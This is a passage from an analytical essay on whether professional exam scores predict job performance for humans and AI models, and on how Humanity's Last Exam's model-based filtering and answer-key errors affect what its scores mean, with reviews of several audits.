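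Patients of doctors in the top quarter on the exam had a 7-day death rate 8.0% lower than patients of doctors in the bottom quarter. With an overall death rate of 3.5%, that is roughly three fewer deaths per 1,000 stays. Readmissions within a week were 9.3% lower. At 30 days, the death rate was only 3.5% lower, and there was no clear difference in readmissions.

Supervisors had also rated the same doctors' competence at the end of their training. These ratings predicted none of the outcomes, even though the supervisors had seen the doctors treat patients and the exam had not required them to treat any. The supervisors may have been too lenient or too inconsistent, but the result still counts against the assumption that watching people work is always more informative than asking them questions.

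A similar result holds when doctors can look things up. The American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM), which runs the certification exam, also offers an open-book assessment of up to 30 questions every three months. ABIM (2025) reported that among more than 4,000 hospitalists, patients of those who scored in the top quarter had a 7-day death rate 8% lower than patients of those in the bottom quarter. The doctors had treated these patients in the two years before the assessment, so this is evidence that knowledge and patient outcomes are correlated, but it doesn't test whether scores predict later outcomes.

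Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025), in *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, compared doctors' scores on the American medical licensing exams with deaths among their hospital patients. The data covered 150,907 patients in Pennsylvania with heart attacks, heart failure, pneumonia, chronic lung disease or strokes, and the 1,744 doctors who treated them. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 6% lower odds of death in hospital (95% confidence interval 1% to 11%). Since 2.7% of the patients died, this is a difference of between one and two deaths per 1,000 patients.

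Death in hospital depends mostly on how ill the patient is, which helps explain why this effect looks small beside a coefficient of 0.4. Abulela and colleagues attributed only about 5% of the variation in the risk of death to differences between doctors, so even a perfect test of a doctor's skill could predict only a little about who survives. The researchers also note that people who failed the exams never became licensed, so range restriction probably makes the link look weaker than it is. However, both the ABIM and the National Board of Medical Examiners, where three of the four researchers worked, have an interest in showing that their exams matter.

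*Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance* (Wakeford, Ludka and colleagues, 2018) linked marks on five postgraduate exams, some written and some practical, to sanctions by the General Medical Council, the British regulator. Between 17,365 and 37,358 doctors had taken each exam. Sanctioned doctors had scored on average 0.68 standard deviations lower than the others, or 0.49 lower when comparing doctors of the same sex, ethnic group and place of training. For the general practitioners' knowledge test, the paper's equation implies that about 4% of doctors near the bottom of the range received a sanction, compared with about 0.4% near the top. The exam is therefore a good guide to relative risk, although the vast majority of low scorers received no sanction.

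The practical exams predicted sanctions better than the knowledge tests did. In an analysis that included both of the general practitioners' exams, an extra standard deviation on the knowledge test was associated with 26% lower odds of a sanction, compared with 43% for the clinical exam, in which actors play patients. This differs from the American result, in which supervisors' ratings added nothing, perhaps because an exam with the same cases for everyone is fairer than a supervisor's general impression.

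Wakeford and colleagues also checked whether higher marks stop mattering above some level, as Kane suspected they might for lawyers. They found no such level, and the log odds of a sanction fell in a straight line from the lowest marks to the highest.

Their study also contains a real case of range restriction. Part 1 of the hospital doctors' exam predicted sanctions when the researchers estimated missing marks for doctors who had not taken the later parts. Among the 20,299 doctors with marks for all three parts, Part 1 had no link with sanctions once the researchers included the other marks in the analysis. They attributed this to earlier selection and to the overlap between Part 1 and Part 2.

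Exam scores were also associated with patient complaints in Canada. Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues, in *Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints*, followed 3,424 doctors who took the exam between 1993 and 1996. Doctors who scored two standard deviations lower in communication had a 38% higher rate of complaints that regulators upheld for further action, according to Patient Care's *MDs with Poor Communication Skills Prime Targets for Patient Complaints*. Multiple-choice scores were associated with complaints overall, but Wellbery, in *Tips from Other Journals*, notes that they were not associated with complaints about communication or quality of care.

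Some smaller studies seem much less favourable. The review *USMLE step 1 and step 2 CK as indicators of resident performance* describes research in family medicine in which licensing scores predicted later exam results but not supervisors' ratings. *Pediatric residency milestone performance is not predicted by the United States Medical Licensing Examination Step 2 Clinical Knowledge* reports the same negative result for ratings at a children's hospital programme in Pittsburgh. These ratings come from the same national system that did not predict patients' deaths in the study by Gray and colleagues, so the problem may be the ratings.

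### Law

The evidence that bar exam scores predict performance is much weaker. Nevada Lawyer's *Bar Exam News* (2023) describes a study of Nevada lawyers with one to five years of experience, in which 37% of 1,414 lawyers (a little over 500) took part. The lawyers' work was rated by supervisors, colleagues, judges and the lawyers themselves in five areas, including legal analysis, finding the relevant facts and writing. The relationship between these ratings and multiple-choice scores was "negligible, although positive". Scores on the essays and practical writing tasks predicted the ratings no better overall, although both correlated modestly with judges' ratings.

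David Faigman, dean of a California law school, and Richard Trachok, chair of Nevada's board of bar examiners, were among the people behind the study. Its participants were volunteers who had passed the exam, so self-selection and range restriction could both have made the observed correlation too low. But the correction formula multiplies that correlation by at most *u*, so a correlation near zero stays near zero under any plausible correction. UC Law SF (2025), Faigman's school, credits the research with prompting reform of the exam in Nevada. A state commission had recommended adding supervised practice and relying more on a test of practical legal tasks.

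The best-known study of lawyers' effectiveness, by law professor Marjorie Shultz and psychologist Sheldon Zedeck, used Law School Admission Test (LSAT) scores and university grades, not bar exam scores. Shultz and Zedeck interviewed lawyers, judges, clients and students and drew up 26 factors that make a lawyer effective, from writing and negotiation to managing stress. About 1,100 graduates of two California law schools then took a set of new tests. According to the California Bar Journal, the graduates named two colleagues and two supervisors who could rate them, which may have inflated the ratings.

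In *Predicting Lawyer Effectiveness*, Shultz and Zedeck report that LSAT scores correlated at 0.42 with first-year law school grades. The scores predicted only 8 of the 26 factors of lawyer effectiveness, two of them in the wrong direction, and the highest correlation was 0.15. A questionnaire about past behaviour predicted 24 of the factors, mostly with correlations in the 0.2s and 0.3s. Both schools had used the LSAT to choose their students, so range restriction, which can lower correlations, is a serious concern. If applicants' scores were 1.5 times as spread out as admitted students' scores, the correlation of 0.15 would rise to 0.22, still well below the figure for grades. Shultz and Zedeck concluded in the abstract of the published version (2011) that admission measures mostly do not predict professional competence.

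*Examining the California Cut Score* (2020) compared bar exam pass marks in up to 48 American jurisdictions with complaints, formal charges and disciplinary action against lawyers between 2013 and 2018, and found no relationship. This result is more relevant to where to set the pass mark than to whether individual scores predict anything. A state's discipline rate also depends on how actively it investigates lawyers.

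The difference between the medical and legal results may come from the exams, but the studies also measured different outcomes. The strongest medical results use deaths and sanctions, whereas the studies of individual lawyers use opinions about their work. The bar exam might appear more predictive if law had an outcome as clear as death.

### Research

For research careers, the most studied test is the Graduate Record Examinations (GRE), which many American universities have used to select doctoral students. *A Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of the Predictive Validity of the Graduate Record Examinations* (Kuncel, Hezlett and Ones, 2001) found that the subject tests, which cover undergraduate knowledge of one field, were the best predictors. After corrections, their scores correlated at about 0.4 with finishing the degree and about 0.2 with research output. The corresponding correlations for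 the general verbal and quantitative tests were about 0.2 and 0.1.

Studies of individual programmes often find no relationship between exam scores and professional or research performance. *The Limitations of the GRE in Predicting Success in Biomedical Graduate School* (Moneta-Koehler et al., 2017) reports on 683 doctoral students at Vanderbilt University. Their GRE General Test scores moderately predicted first-semester grades, but not who finished the doctorate or how many first-author papers they published. The university had considered GRE scores when it admitted these students, which could easily have hidden a weak relationship.

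The review of licensing scores and resident performance includes one study of doctors training as blood and cancer specialists. Their licensing scores predicted later exam results but not how many awards, conference abstracts or publications they had.

With a correlation of 0.2, the higher-scoring student in a pair later publishes more than the other in about 56% of pairs. Publication counts are a poor measure of good research, since they also depend on the supervisor, the field and whether the experiments happen to work. Even so, the evidence from humans supports using exam scores to measure research ability much less than it supports using them to measure medical competence.

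### Whether the human figures carry over to AI models

A validity coefficient describes a particular group of people, and exam scores in that group correlate with many things besides knowledge. British regulators punish doctors for dishonesty and criminal convictions as well as for poor medicine, and knowing more pharmacology does little to make a doctor honest. Wakeford and colleagues suggest that the psychological processes behind successful study are similar to those behind good conduct. If so, the exam is partly an indirect test of character.

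Shared causes of this kind can produce a sizeable correlation on their own. Suppose good supervised training correlates at 0.6 with both exam scores and the quality of someone's work, and the knowledge tested contributes nothing to the work. Scores and work quality would still correlate at 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, close to the figure for job knowledge tests. Models have not had that training, so this part of the correlation is no reason to expect good work from them.

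The limits of human memory also make people's scores more informative. People forget facts they rarely use, so a doctor who remembers how to treat an uncommon poisoning has often seen a case or worked with someone who has. A model may know the treatment just as well from a textbook alone.

Exams also leave out abilities that nearly every candidate has. Medical exams don't test whether a graduate can notice that a chart belongs to a different patient, or remember in the afternoon what a colleague said that morning. Abilities that hardly vary among the people in a study cannot affect the study's validity coefficient, however essential they are to the job. If a model lacks one of them, it could match a doctor's exam score and still do much worse work, and no one could have predicted this from the human data.

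The contrast between medicine and law partly fits this account. American doctors spend years in supervised training, whereas Nevada Lawyer calls law the only profession or trade in the country that requires no training or apprenticeship before practice. Exam scores predict results in medicine but barely do in law. However, two professions are too few to settle the matter, especially when researchers measured performance so differently in each.

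Some of the correlation between people's exam scores and their job performance probably comes from knowledge itself. Otherwise it is hard to explain why an exam predicted patients' deaths when supervisors' ratings of the same doctors did not. That part of the correlation could carry over to a model. A model might even do better work than a person with the same score, because it does not get tired and can check every case against everything it knows.

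Even if the correlations between exam scores and job performance in humans do not hold for AI models, models with higher scores could still do better professional work. Developers who are good at making models knowledgeable may also be good at making them careful and persistent. Researchers would have to measure this correlation in models directly, and later comparisons with graded professional work begin to do so.

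Such a study needs many models. With 20 models, an observed correlation of 0.40 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.72. Models from the same developer are also similar to each other, so they provide less evidence than 20 independent cases would. Range restriction is also a problem, because the leading models' scores on GPQA Diamond are close together. Adding older models widens the range, but newer models are better at almost everything, so researchers would also need to check whether scores still predict work performance among models of similar age and size.

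A developer could test whether knowledge itself improves the work by training one copy of a model on the facts of a field, leaving another copy unchanged, and having experts grade both on real tasks without knowing which is which. Adding human professionals to the trial would show whether a given exam score predicts the same quality of work from a model as from a person. If models consistently do worse work than people with equal scores, predictions based on human data overstate the models' competence. Those predictions understate it if the models consistently do better.

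In The Bar Examiner, Kane described an ideal assessment in which examiners watch each candidate handle a representative and large enough sample of the situations that arise in practice, and judge the performance accurately. A model can attempt a hundred such cases in an afternoon, which no law graduate could, but experts still have to write the cases and grade the results.

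## What happens when questions that models can answer are removed

A medical licensing exam can keep a question on the signs of sepsis even if nearly every candidate gets it right, because a doctor who gets it wrong is dangerous. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) would have excluded the same question if the leading models answered it correctly. This filter made the benchmark hard, but it also changed what the scores mean.

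### How HLE's filter worked

According to Phan and colleagues, the system put each text-only question to six models: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1, o1-mini, and o1-preview. Questions with images went only to the first four because the other two could not process them. A question that required an exact answer could pass only if every model got it wrong, but a multiple-choice question could pass even if one model got it right.

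The looser rule allows for lucky guesses. If six models guess blindly among five options, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 74%. A rule that required all six models to fail would therefore discard about three-quarters of the multiple-choice questions that no model could solve. Allowing one right answer reduces that share to about 34%. Blind guessing rarely produces an exact number or name, so the strict rule would discard few of the other questions because of lucky guesses.

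The Nature paper's rule requires models to do worse on average than random guessing. It agrees with this one for a text question with five options, since one success in six is 17%, below the 20% expected from guessing. The two rules disagree for image questions, where one success in four is 25%.

When the same models took the finished exam, they scored above zero, partly because they answer inconsistently. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly on any run. On the first run it gets about 300 right, and the filter removes them. On a second run it gets about 210 of the remaining 700 right, which is 30% again, because the questions it happened to get right the first time were no easier for it than the rest.

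Real pools are more mixed. If the model has a 60% chance on 500 of the 1,000 questions and no chance on the other 500, it also scores 30% at first. The filter then leaves 200 of the questions it has a chance on and all 500 of the others, and the model gets 120 of those 700 right, or 17%. The more consistently a model fails the same questions, the closer its second score will be to zero.

By that standard, HLE's filter mostly kept questions that the models consistently failed. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* reports scores between 2.7% and 8.0% for the four filter models in its main results table. They did better on multiple-choice questions than on exact-answer ones, as expected given the looser rule for multiple-choice questions. HLE's makers chose not to run the filter repeatedly to lower these scores. Luck on a second attempt can therefore explain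 a few points on HLE, but very little of the later rise to 55.5%.

### Why equally able models can score differently

Filtering can also favour models that weren't used for the filtering. Suppose models A and B each solve 60% of a pool, and 45% of the pool consists of questions that both solve. Removing the questions A solves leaves 40% of the pool. A now scores zero, if it answers consistently. B still solves the 15% of the original pool that A could not, so it scores 15/40, or 37.5%. B looks far better than A on the filtered set, even though they scored the same on the full pool.

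Removing the questions A solved also exaggerates progress. If A's successor solves 70% of the original pool, including 50% that A also solved, it scores 20/40, or 50%, on the filtered set. Its gain over A is 10 points on the full pool but 50 points on the filtered set, where A scores zero.

*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports an early experiment that filtered four language tests with each of 18 models in turn. The method trained many simple classifiers on a model's internal representation of the examples, removed the examples that the classifiers usually got right, and repeated the process until there was little left to remove. In one of the tests, a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Most models scored 80% to 90% on the full version. After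 filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for guessing.

The ranking of the models changed depending on which one the researchers used as the filter. A model usually fell several places, and never rose, when the filter used the same underlying model. Some of this reordering was probably noise, since scores between 35% and 45% are close enough for a few questions to change the order. On the two tests that were harder before filtering, stronger models still tended to rank above weaker ones.

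Phang and colleagues also studied test sets whose questions people wrote to try to fool a particular model, which is closer to how HLE's contributors worked. In two rounds of one such set, the targeted model later scored well below chance, while most other models scored at about chance. The models in these experiments are tiny by current standards, and only a few such sets existed to study.

Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, tested current models on 11,990 multiple-choice questions from a Ukrainian exam for would-be appeal judges. The study's filter had a different purpose from HLE's. It removed questions that a model could answer from the four options alone, with the question hidden. One question asks what a child under 14 may legally do alone. The right option is "minor everyday transactions", and a wrong one is "various everyday transactions", a phrase the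 law doesn't use. Someone who knows the civil code may recognize its wording without seeing the question.

Ovcharov showed Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 each set of options eight times in random order, without the question, and removed any question that it answered correctly five times or more. Haiku's score with the question hidden fell from 38% on the full set to 20% on the 8,128 questions that remained, below the 25% expected from guessing. But OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 52% on the remaining questions without seeing them, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 49%. Most of the weaker models scored close to what their tendency to favour certain answer letters would predict.

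The filter found a real weakness, because eleven of the twelve other models in the main experiment scored between 52% and 79% on the rejected items with the question hidden. But it missed some of what a stronger model could exploit. Ovcharov also looked for signs that the strong models had memorised the published exam and found none that explained their scores. The result comes from one exam and one filtering model, so it doesn't show that every such filter fails.

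HLE is less exposed to both problems. Only a quarter of its questions are multiple-choice, and its filter used six models, although they came from just three companies. DeepSeek R1, which was not one of the six, scored 8.5% on the text-only questions, close to o1's 8.0% on the full set. Claude 4 Sonnet, released after the exam, scored 7.8%. If being absent from the filter gave a model a large advantage, these two should have scored higher.

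### How filtering concentrates wrong answer keys

Filtering out questions that a model is marked as answering correctly can raise the share of questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that gives the right answer to such a question is marked wrong. If 50 of 1,000 questions have wrong keys and a model solves 80% of the other 950, the filter removes 760 questions. It leaves 190 questions with correct keys and, unless the model makes the same mistake as the key, all 50 with wrong keys. The share of wrong keys rises from 5% to 21% (50 of 240).

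A better filtering model leaves a larger share of faulty questions in the test. If it solved 95% of the sound questions, about 48 of them would remain alongside the 50 faulty ones, and more than half the questions in the finished test would have wrong answer keys.

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this effect on ImageNet, the photograph-sorting test, whose 50,000 validation images people have relabelled twice. The calculation uses the formula

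θ = π*c*/*f*

where θ is the share of wrong labels after filtering, π is the share before it, *c* is the share of wrongly labelled items that survive, and *f* is the share of all items that survive. For the pool of 1,000 questions, this gives 0.05 × 1/0.24 ≈ 0.21.

By the more recent relabelling, 11.1% of all the images had wrong labels. The share was 28% among the images that one older model got wrong, and 61% among those that all 66 models in the main group got wrong. Only 11% of that last group were the kind a test-maker wants, correctly labelled pictures of a single object in which no model recognised anything that was really there. Guo points out that a filter this strict works much like a tool for detecting label errors, except that the test-maker keeps the images it flags.

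Careful checking after the filtering can remove many of the faulty items. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that an earlier model had failed to recognise, and people picked out the clear ones after the filtering. In Guo's audit, about 10% of its labels were wrong, no higher a share than in ImageNet itself. HLE's reviewers also worked after the model filter, but checking an answer about endiandric acid takes much more expertise than checking whether a photograph shows a dog. Later audits of HLE and similar sets measure how many errors the reviewers missed.

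A benchmark can have many wrong answer keys and still rank models in nearly the same order. Guo found that 32% of the ImageNet images in ImageNet-Hard, another filtered set, had no correct label among the accepted answers. Rescoring the models on those images changed the best model's accuracy by about one point and moved models in the top ten by at most two places.

A much larger change occurred on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 405B made the same number of errors on the original, but on a corrected version Llama made eight times as many as Claude, according to *LLM Olympiad* (2026). Models already solved nearly all of the problems, so many of their remaining "errors" were faults in the answer key, and a filter that removed the problems models answered correctly would have kept these faulty ones.

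### Obscure facts and trick questions

Removing questions that models can answer also changes what a test covers. Textbooks, guidelines and websites repeat the knowledge that practitioners use every day, so models have usually learned it, and the filter removes questions about it. Questions about facts that appear in only one or two specialist papers are more likely to remain.

Suppose a pool of 1,000 medical questions has 900 on routine practice and 100 on rare details. A model that answers 95% of the routine questions and 40% of the rare ones correctly scores 89.5% overall. Removing the questions it answers correctly leaves 45 routine questions and 60 rare ones, so rare details go from a tenth of the test to more than half. The model's score falls to around zero, although its medical ability has not changed.

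HLE encouraged contributors to write questions that models would fail, because only those questions could earn prize money and co-authorship. A good question about everyday practice in the contributor's field would probably have earned nothing. The screening did not show why a model had failed, so a trick question, such as a familiar problem with one condition changed, could pass as easily as a deep one. An ambiguous question, or one whose author had made a mistake, could also pass. Contributors whose questions did not pass could reword them and try again, which gave them more chances to find wording that confused the models.

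Human reviewers were supposed to catch such questions, and the organisers also judged quality when they awarded the prizes. Phan and colleagues warned that questions might be merely "adversarial to models", but their rules for reviewers allowed questions below graduate level if the models failed them. Failing such a question shows that a model has a gap, possibly an important one, but is weak evidence of how close the model is to expert level.

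This account of HLE's content is based on how the filter and the rewards worked, not on a comparison of accepted and rejected questions. But changing the mix of questions does alter results in other tests. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) drew 1,000-question sets from a large pool in four ways and repeated this 100 times. The models' order could stay broadly the same while individual models changed places, sometimes enough to change which one a buyer would pick.

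Because the makers had left out most of what the models already knew, a score below 10% in early 2025 did not mean that models had less than a tenth of an expert's knowledge, and it was poor evidence that they lacked professional competence. The later rise to 55.5% did not mean that expertise had grown at the same rate, either. Some of the original questions may have been only slightly too hard for the models of 2024, so a modest improvement could have let models answer many of them at once. The newer models do answer many more of these questions, but the filtered score alone does not measure how much more of a field they have mastered.

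### The case for filtering and how to do it better

Test-makers have a good reason to filter, since a saturated test cannot rank models. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) began with 56 tests and dropped four because the models' scores left too little room to rank them reliably. Filtering also saves expensive labour, since HLE's specialists did not have to review most of the submissions. Phang and colleagues found problems with filtering but still considered it a viable way to build harder tests.

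A less strict filter than HLE's, which kept only questions that the models had failed, can avoid some of those problems. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis began scoring models on a harder subset of CritPt v2, a set of 70 research-level physics questions. The company removed only the 30 questions that seven leading models had each solved in all five attempts. A question that each model solves 90% of the time would almost certainly have stayed in, because the chance of 35 successes in a row is only about 2.5%.

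Even so, scores on the subset are not directly comparable with scores on the full set. A model that solved all 30 removed questions and half of the other 40 would score 71% on the full set but 50% on the subset. Publishing both scores would prevent most of the confusion.

Ovcharov recommends filtering with several models from different companies and accepting that fewer questions will survive. Phang and colleagues suggest something similar, but note that this would not stop a filter from favouring examples on which human annotators disagree. They also advise against using the filtering models to measure how hard the finished test is. To deal with wrong labels, Guo proposes that test-makers try their filter on a set that people have already relabelled and report how many errors it lets through.

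Rewriting the wrong options is less promising. Ovcharov replaced them with correct answers to other questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's score without the question fell from 39% to 17%. That is well below chance, so a model could gain by avoiding the options that looked right. Ovcharov did not find that the options gave away the answers in a set of Swiss law exams, where they only listed statements from the question by number, such as "i and iii".

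None of these measures would restore the questions about routine knowledge that the filter removes. Test-makers could keep some of them by setting aside a random sample of sound questions before filtering, then giving it to both models and working specialists. Specialists could also rate how often each question's subject comes up in their work, which would show whether a rising score comes from knowledge they use or from rare details.

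## Audits of the answer keys

Few people can check a question that only a few specialists can answer. HLE's reviewers had graduate degrees in the relevant field, but a degree in biology doesn't equip someone to confirm how many tendons a hummingbird's tail bone supports. According to Phan and colleagues, reviewers did not have to verify a contributor's full solution if that would take "more than 5 minutes". Their main job was to judge whether the question followed the guidelines. The organisers relied on a public review to find remaining errors. They checked each report by hand and consulted the question's author where necessary.

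Thorough checking is expensive. David Rein, GPQA's first author, has said that the much smaller GPQA set cost about $120,000, or roughly two hours of paid time per question. Each of the two specialists who checked a question spent about 15 minutes on it.

A reviewer who rejects an answer may be mistaken. "Humanity's Last Exam" therefore reports an expert disagreement rate, the share of questions on which reviewing specialists reject the answer key. The true share of wrong answers in the key could be higher or lower.

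### FutureHouse's audit

FutureHouse, which develops AI agents that search the scientific literature, tested one on HLE's biology and chemistry questions, found many of them puzzling, and began comparing the answer key with published research. In July 2025 it announced that 29% of the text-only questions in those subjects, plus or minus 3.7 percentage points, had answers that directly conflicted with peer-reviewed literature. FutureHouse combined human review with AI analysis, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

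One question asks which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a percentage of all terrestrial matter. Noble gases, such as helium and neon, share a column of the periodic table and rarely react. The answer key gives oganesson, an artificial element at the bottom of that column. FutureHouse objected that only five atoms of it have ever been made, that nobody has measured its properties, and that theory predicts it is a solid, which some chemists think would be too reactive to count as noble. Papers on the abundance of noble gases, including one from 2002, leave it out. The key has some logic, since hardly anything is rarer than oganesson, but the published literature would have supported radon as the answer. FutureHouse also considered the question trivia, well short of PhD-level research.

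Another disputed question, closer to professional practice, is how long a single-dose ampoule, a small sealed container of medicine, remains usable after someone opens it in a sterile environment. The key gives one hour and cites the American standard for preparing sterile medicines. FutureHouse read the standard as allowing an hour only for vials, so an ampoule would have to be used immediately, and an independent expert agreed. FutureHouse concluded that the mistake probably came from a presentation on the California pharmacy regulator's website, and noted that AI search tools often give the same answer after reading that presentation.

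FutureHouse blamed the incentive to write questions that models would fail, which it thought led to trick questions that confused even the people who wrote them. The model filter would have made this worse, because it tends to keep questions whose keys are wrong. FutureHouse released the questions that passed its own checks as a smaller set, HLE Bio/Chem Gold.

### The reply from HLE's makers

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* describes two audits that HLE's organisers ran before its release. They recruited students from top American universities to solve a sample of 200 questions in full. When a student flagged an error, the organisers, the student and the question's author discussed it until they agreed. The first audit revealed several common kinds of faulty question, such as those that relied on rounded numbers, and the organisers removed or revised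 similar questions. They then audited a new sample of 200.

This process gave a final expert disagreement rate of 15.4% for the public set. With a sample of 200, the margin of error is about five points, so the rate for the whole set could plausibly be between 10% and 20%. The term "expert" somewhat overstates the auditors' qualifications, since they were students, but they did solve the questions, which the original reviewers were not required to do.

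After FutureHouse's announcement, the makers ran a separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions and found a disagreement rate of about 18%. If a single dissenting reviewer had been enough to flag a question, the rate would have been 25%, much closer to FutureHouse's 29%.

### Why the figures differ

The number of reviewers matters a great deal, even if all of them are equally competent. Suppose that 10% of the answers in a key are wrong, and that each reviewer catches 80% of the wrong answers but also mistakenly rejects 10% of the right ones. The share of questions that reviewers flag then depends on the rule:

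| Rule for flagging a question | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| One reviewer, who rejects the answer | 17% |
| Two reviewers, at least one of whom rejects it | 27% |
| Two reviewers, both of whom reject it | 7% |

The calculation assumes that the reviewers make mistakes independently. The true error rate is 10% in every row, but one rule produces an estimate nearly three times that high and another produces one that is too low.

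*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a correction for mistakes by people who mark models' answers, and it works equally well for people who check an answer key. If reviewers accept a share *r* of all answers, a share *s* of the right ones and a share *α* of the wrong ones, then the true share of right answers is

θ = (*r* − *α*) / (*s* − *α*)

In the example with one reviewer, this gives (0.83 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.90, as it should. An auditor could estimate *s* and *α* by mixing in questions whose answers are certain, deliberately changing the key for half of them, and counting how many of the unchanged and changed keys the reviewers accept.

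HLE's reviewers also talked to each other, which the example leaves out. In several cases, one reviewer settled the matter with a decades-old paper or a basic concept that the others had missed. This is a good reason to use several reviewers, but it also means that a lone dissenter is sometimes right.

Letting question writers reply to the auditors probably lowered the makers' figure as well. A writer can clear up a misunderstanding that would otherwise count as an error. But the writer also knows more about the question than a student auditor does and has a reason to defend it, since each accepted question earned co-authorship and sometimes a prize. Some auditors may therefore have deferred to writers who were wrong.

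The HLE consortium also says that some questions draw on contributors' own experiments, which outside reviewers often cannot verify in the literature. Reviewers who search for conflicting papers could wrongly reject such a question. But an answer that nobody outside one laboratory can confirm is a weak basis for marking other answers wrong.

The consortium's last explanation is that some outside reviewers looked for sources to support an answer in its own right, when the multiple-choice question asked only for the most plausible of the options. One question that FutureHouse criticised asks what adult snakeflies, a group of predatory insects, "have been recorded feeding on". The answer key gives nectar. In explaining the answer, the question's author cites several papers and adds that three of the other options are found in New Zealand, where no snakefly has ever been found. FutureHouse could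 not find any record of snakeflies eating nectar.

A test-taker could reach the expected answer partly by elimination, although that would leave fungus as well as nectar. But the question asks what people have recorded, so the answer should depend on whether a record exists. The defence would be more convincing if such questions told test-takers to choose the most plausible option. Without that instruction, a careful biologist may lose a point for insisting on evidence.

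### HLE-Verified

In *HLE-Verified* (2026), Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba, the Chinese company that makes the Qwen models, tried to check all 2,500 questions. Outside specialists, mostly with master's degrees or doctorates, judged each question, its answer and the question author's solution. Several models also attempted each question eight times. In-house experts then made the decision. If a question seemed faulty but repairable, two independent teams proposed corrections, and the in-house experts chose or combined them.

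The current version lists 668 questions as sound, 1,143 as repaired and 689 as uncertain. The first version, in February 2026, listed 641 as sound and 1,170 as repaired. In both versions, the auditors approved only about a quarter of the original questions without changes.

The other three-quarters did not necessarily have wrong answers. The auditors required positive evidence that a question was sound, so failing to find a fault was not enough. They also repaired some questions in which only the written solution was faulty, and such faults do not affect scores. The auditors could not settle the 689 uncertain questions, for instance because experts still disagreed or the answer depended on an unusual assumption.

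The scores allow a better comparison with the earlier audits. Zhai and colleagues tested seven models on the text-only questions before and after the repairs, and reported separate results for questions whose wording or answer they had changed.

| Model | All, original | All, repaired | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
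| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

Most models gained 7 to 10 points overall and 30 to 40 points on the changed questions. If scores on the unchanged questions stayed about the same, dividing the overall gain by the gain on changed questions gives the share of questions that the auditors changed. For GPT-5.2 this is 9.95/38.04, or about 26%, and the figure is nearly the same for four other models. Some changes only fixed notation or wording, so fewer than 26% of the questions were changed because the answer was wrong. The uncertain questions may contain more wrong answers. HLE-Verified therefore seems broadly compatible with the makers' 15.4%,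 although its headline numbers look far worse.

Repairing the errors broke a tie between Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max but otherwise left the ranking unchanged. It also made models seem closer to expert level. GPT-5.2 went from answering a third of the questions correctly to well over two-fifths, with no change to the model.

Models also looked less overconfident after the repairs. Calibration error, the gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy, fell from 63 to 28 points for GPT-5.2 on the changed questions. When the auditors repaired a faulty question, models' average confidence in their answers rose by 2 to 11 points. Unusually low confidence may therefore help auditors find questions with faulty wording.

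Some corrections were straightforward. In one medical question, a patient had complete paralysis of the oculomotor nerve, which controls most eye movements. The original answer for the site of damage was the reticular formation, a network that runs through the brainstem. The auditors changed it to the midbrain, where the nerve originates.

Another repair is more debatable. Speculative decoding speeds up a language model by having a second model draft text for the first to accept or reject. The question was how often the first model should accept the draft when the two models are identical. The original answer was less than always, because graphics chips carry out drafting and checking slightly differently, and the tiny numerical differences can lead to rejections. The auditors changed the answer to always, which is correct in theory. An engineer who had run the system might still defend the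 original answer, but the audit had no stage at which the question's author could do so.

Problems also varied by subject. Among questions that did not pass the first check, the auditors judged more than a third of the answers in mathematics and in biology or medicine to be wrong. They could not decide on about two-thirds to three-quarters of the answers in physics, engineering and the humanities. Scores on HLE's medical questions are therefore a less reliable measure of medical knowledge than the overall disagreement rate suggests. The humanities figures reflect the difficulty of checking such answers more than the number of wrong ones.

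### When models help with the audit

FutureHouse's audit and HLE-Verified both used models, which risks circularity. If auditors focus on questions where models' answers differ from the key, they will miss mistakes that the models and the key share. Auditors may also find a model's fluent but wrong solution persuasive, especially outside their narrow speciality. Models would then score better on the corrected set partly because models were used to correct it.

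As a precaution, Zhai and colleagues treated the models' attempts only as a reason to look again, and people made the final decision. Qwen3-Max, from the auditors' own company, gained no more than its competitors did.

Even so, the scores are a possible warning sign that the auditors tended to adopt answers on which many models agreed. All seven models scored between 43% and 52% on the repaired questions, although their scores on the full repaired set ranged from 29% to 48%. Grok 4.1 scored 43% on the repaired questions and, by the same arithmetic as before, only about 24% on the rest.

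Another, more innocent explanation is that many of the repaired questions are easy. Easy questions were much more likely to survive HLE's filter if their keys were wrong, so models of all kinds should do well on them once auditors correct the keys. To tell the two explanations apart, specialists could solve a random sample of the repaired questions without seeing any model's answer.

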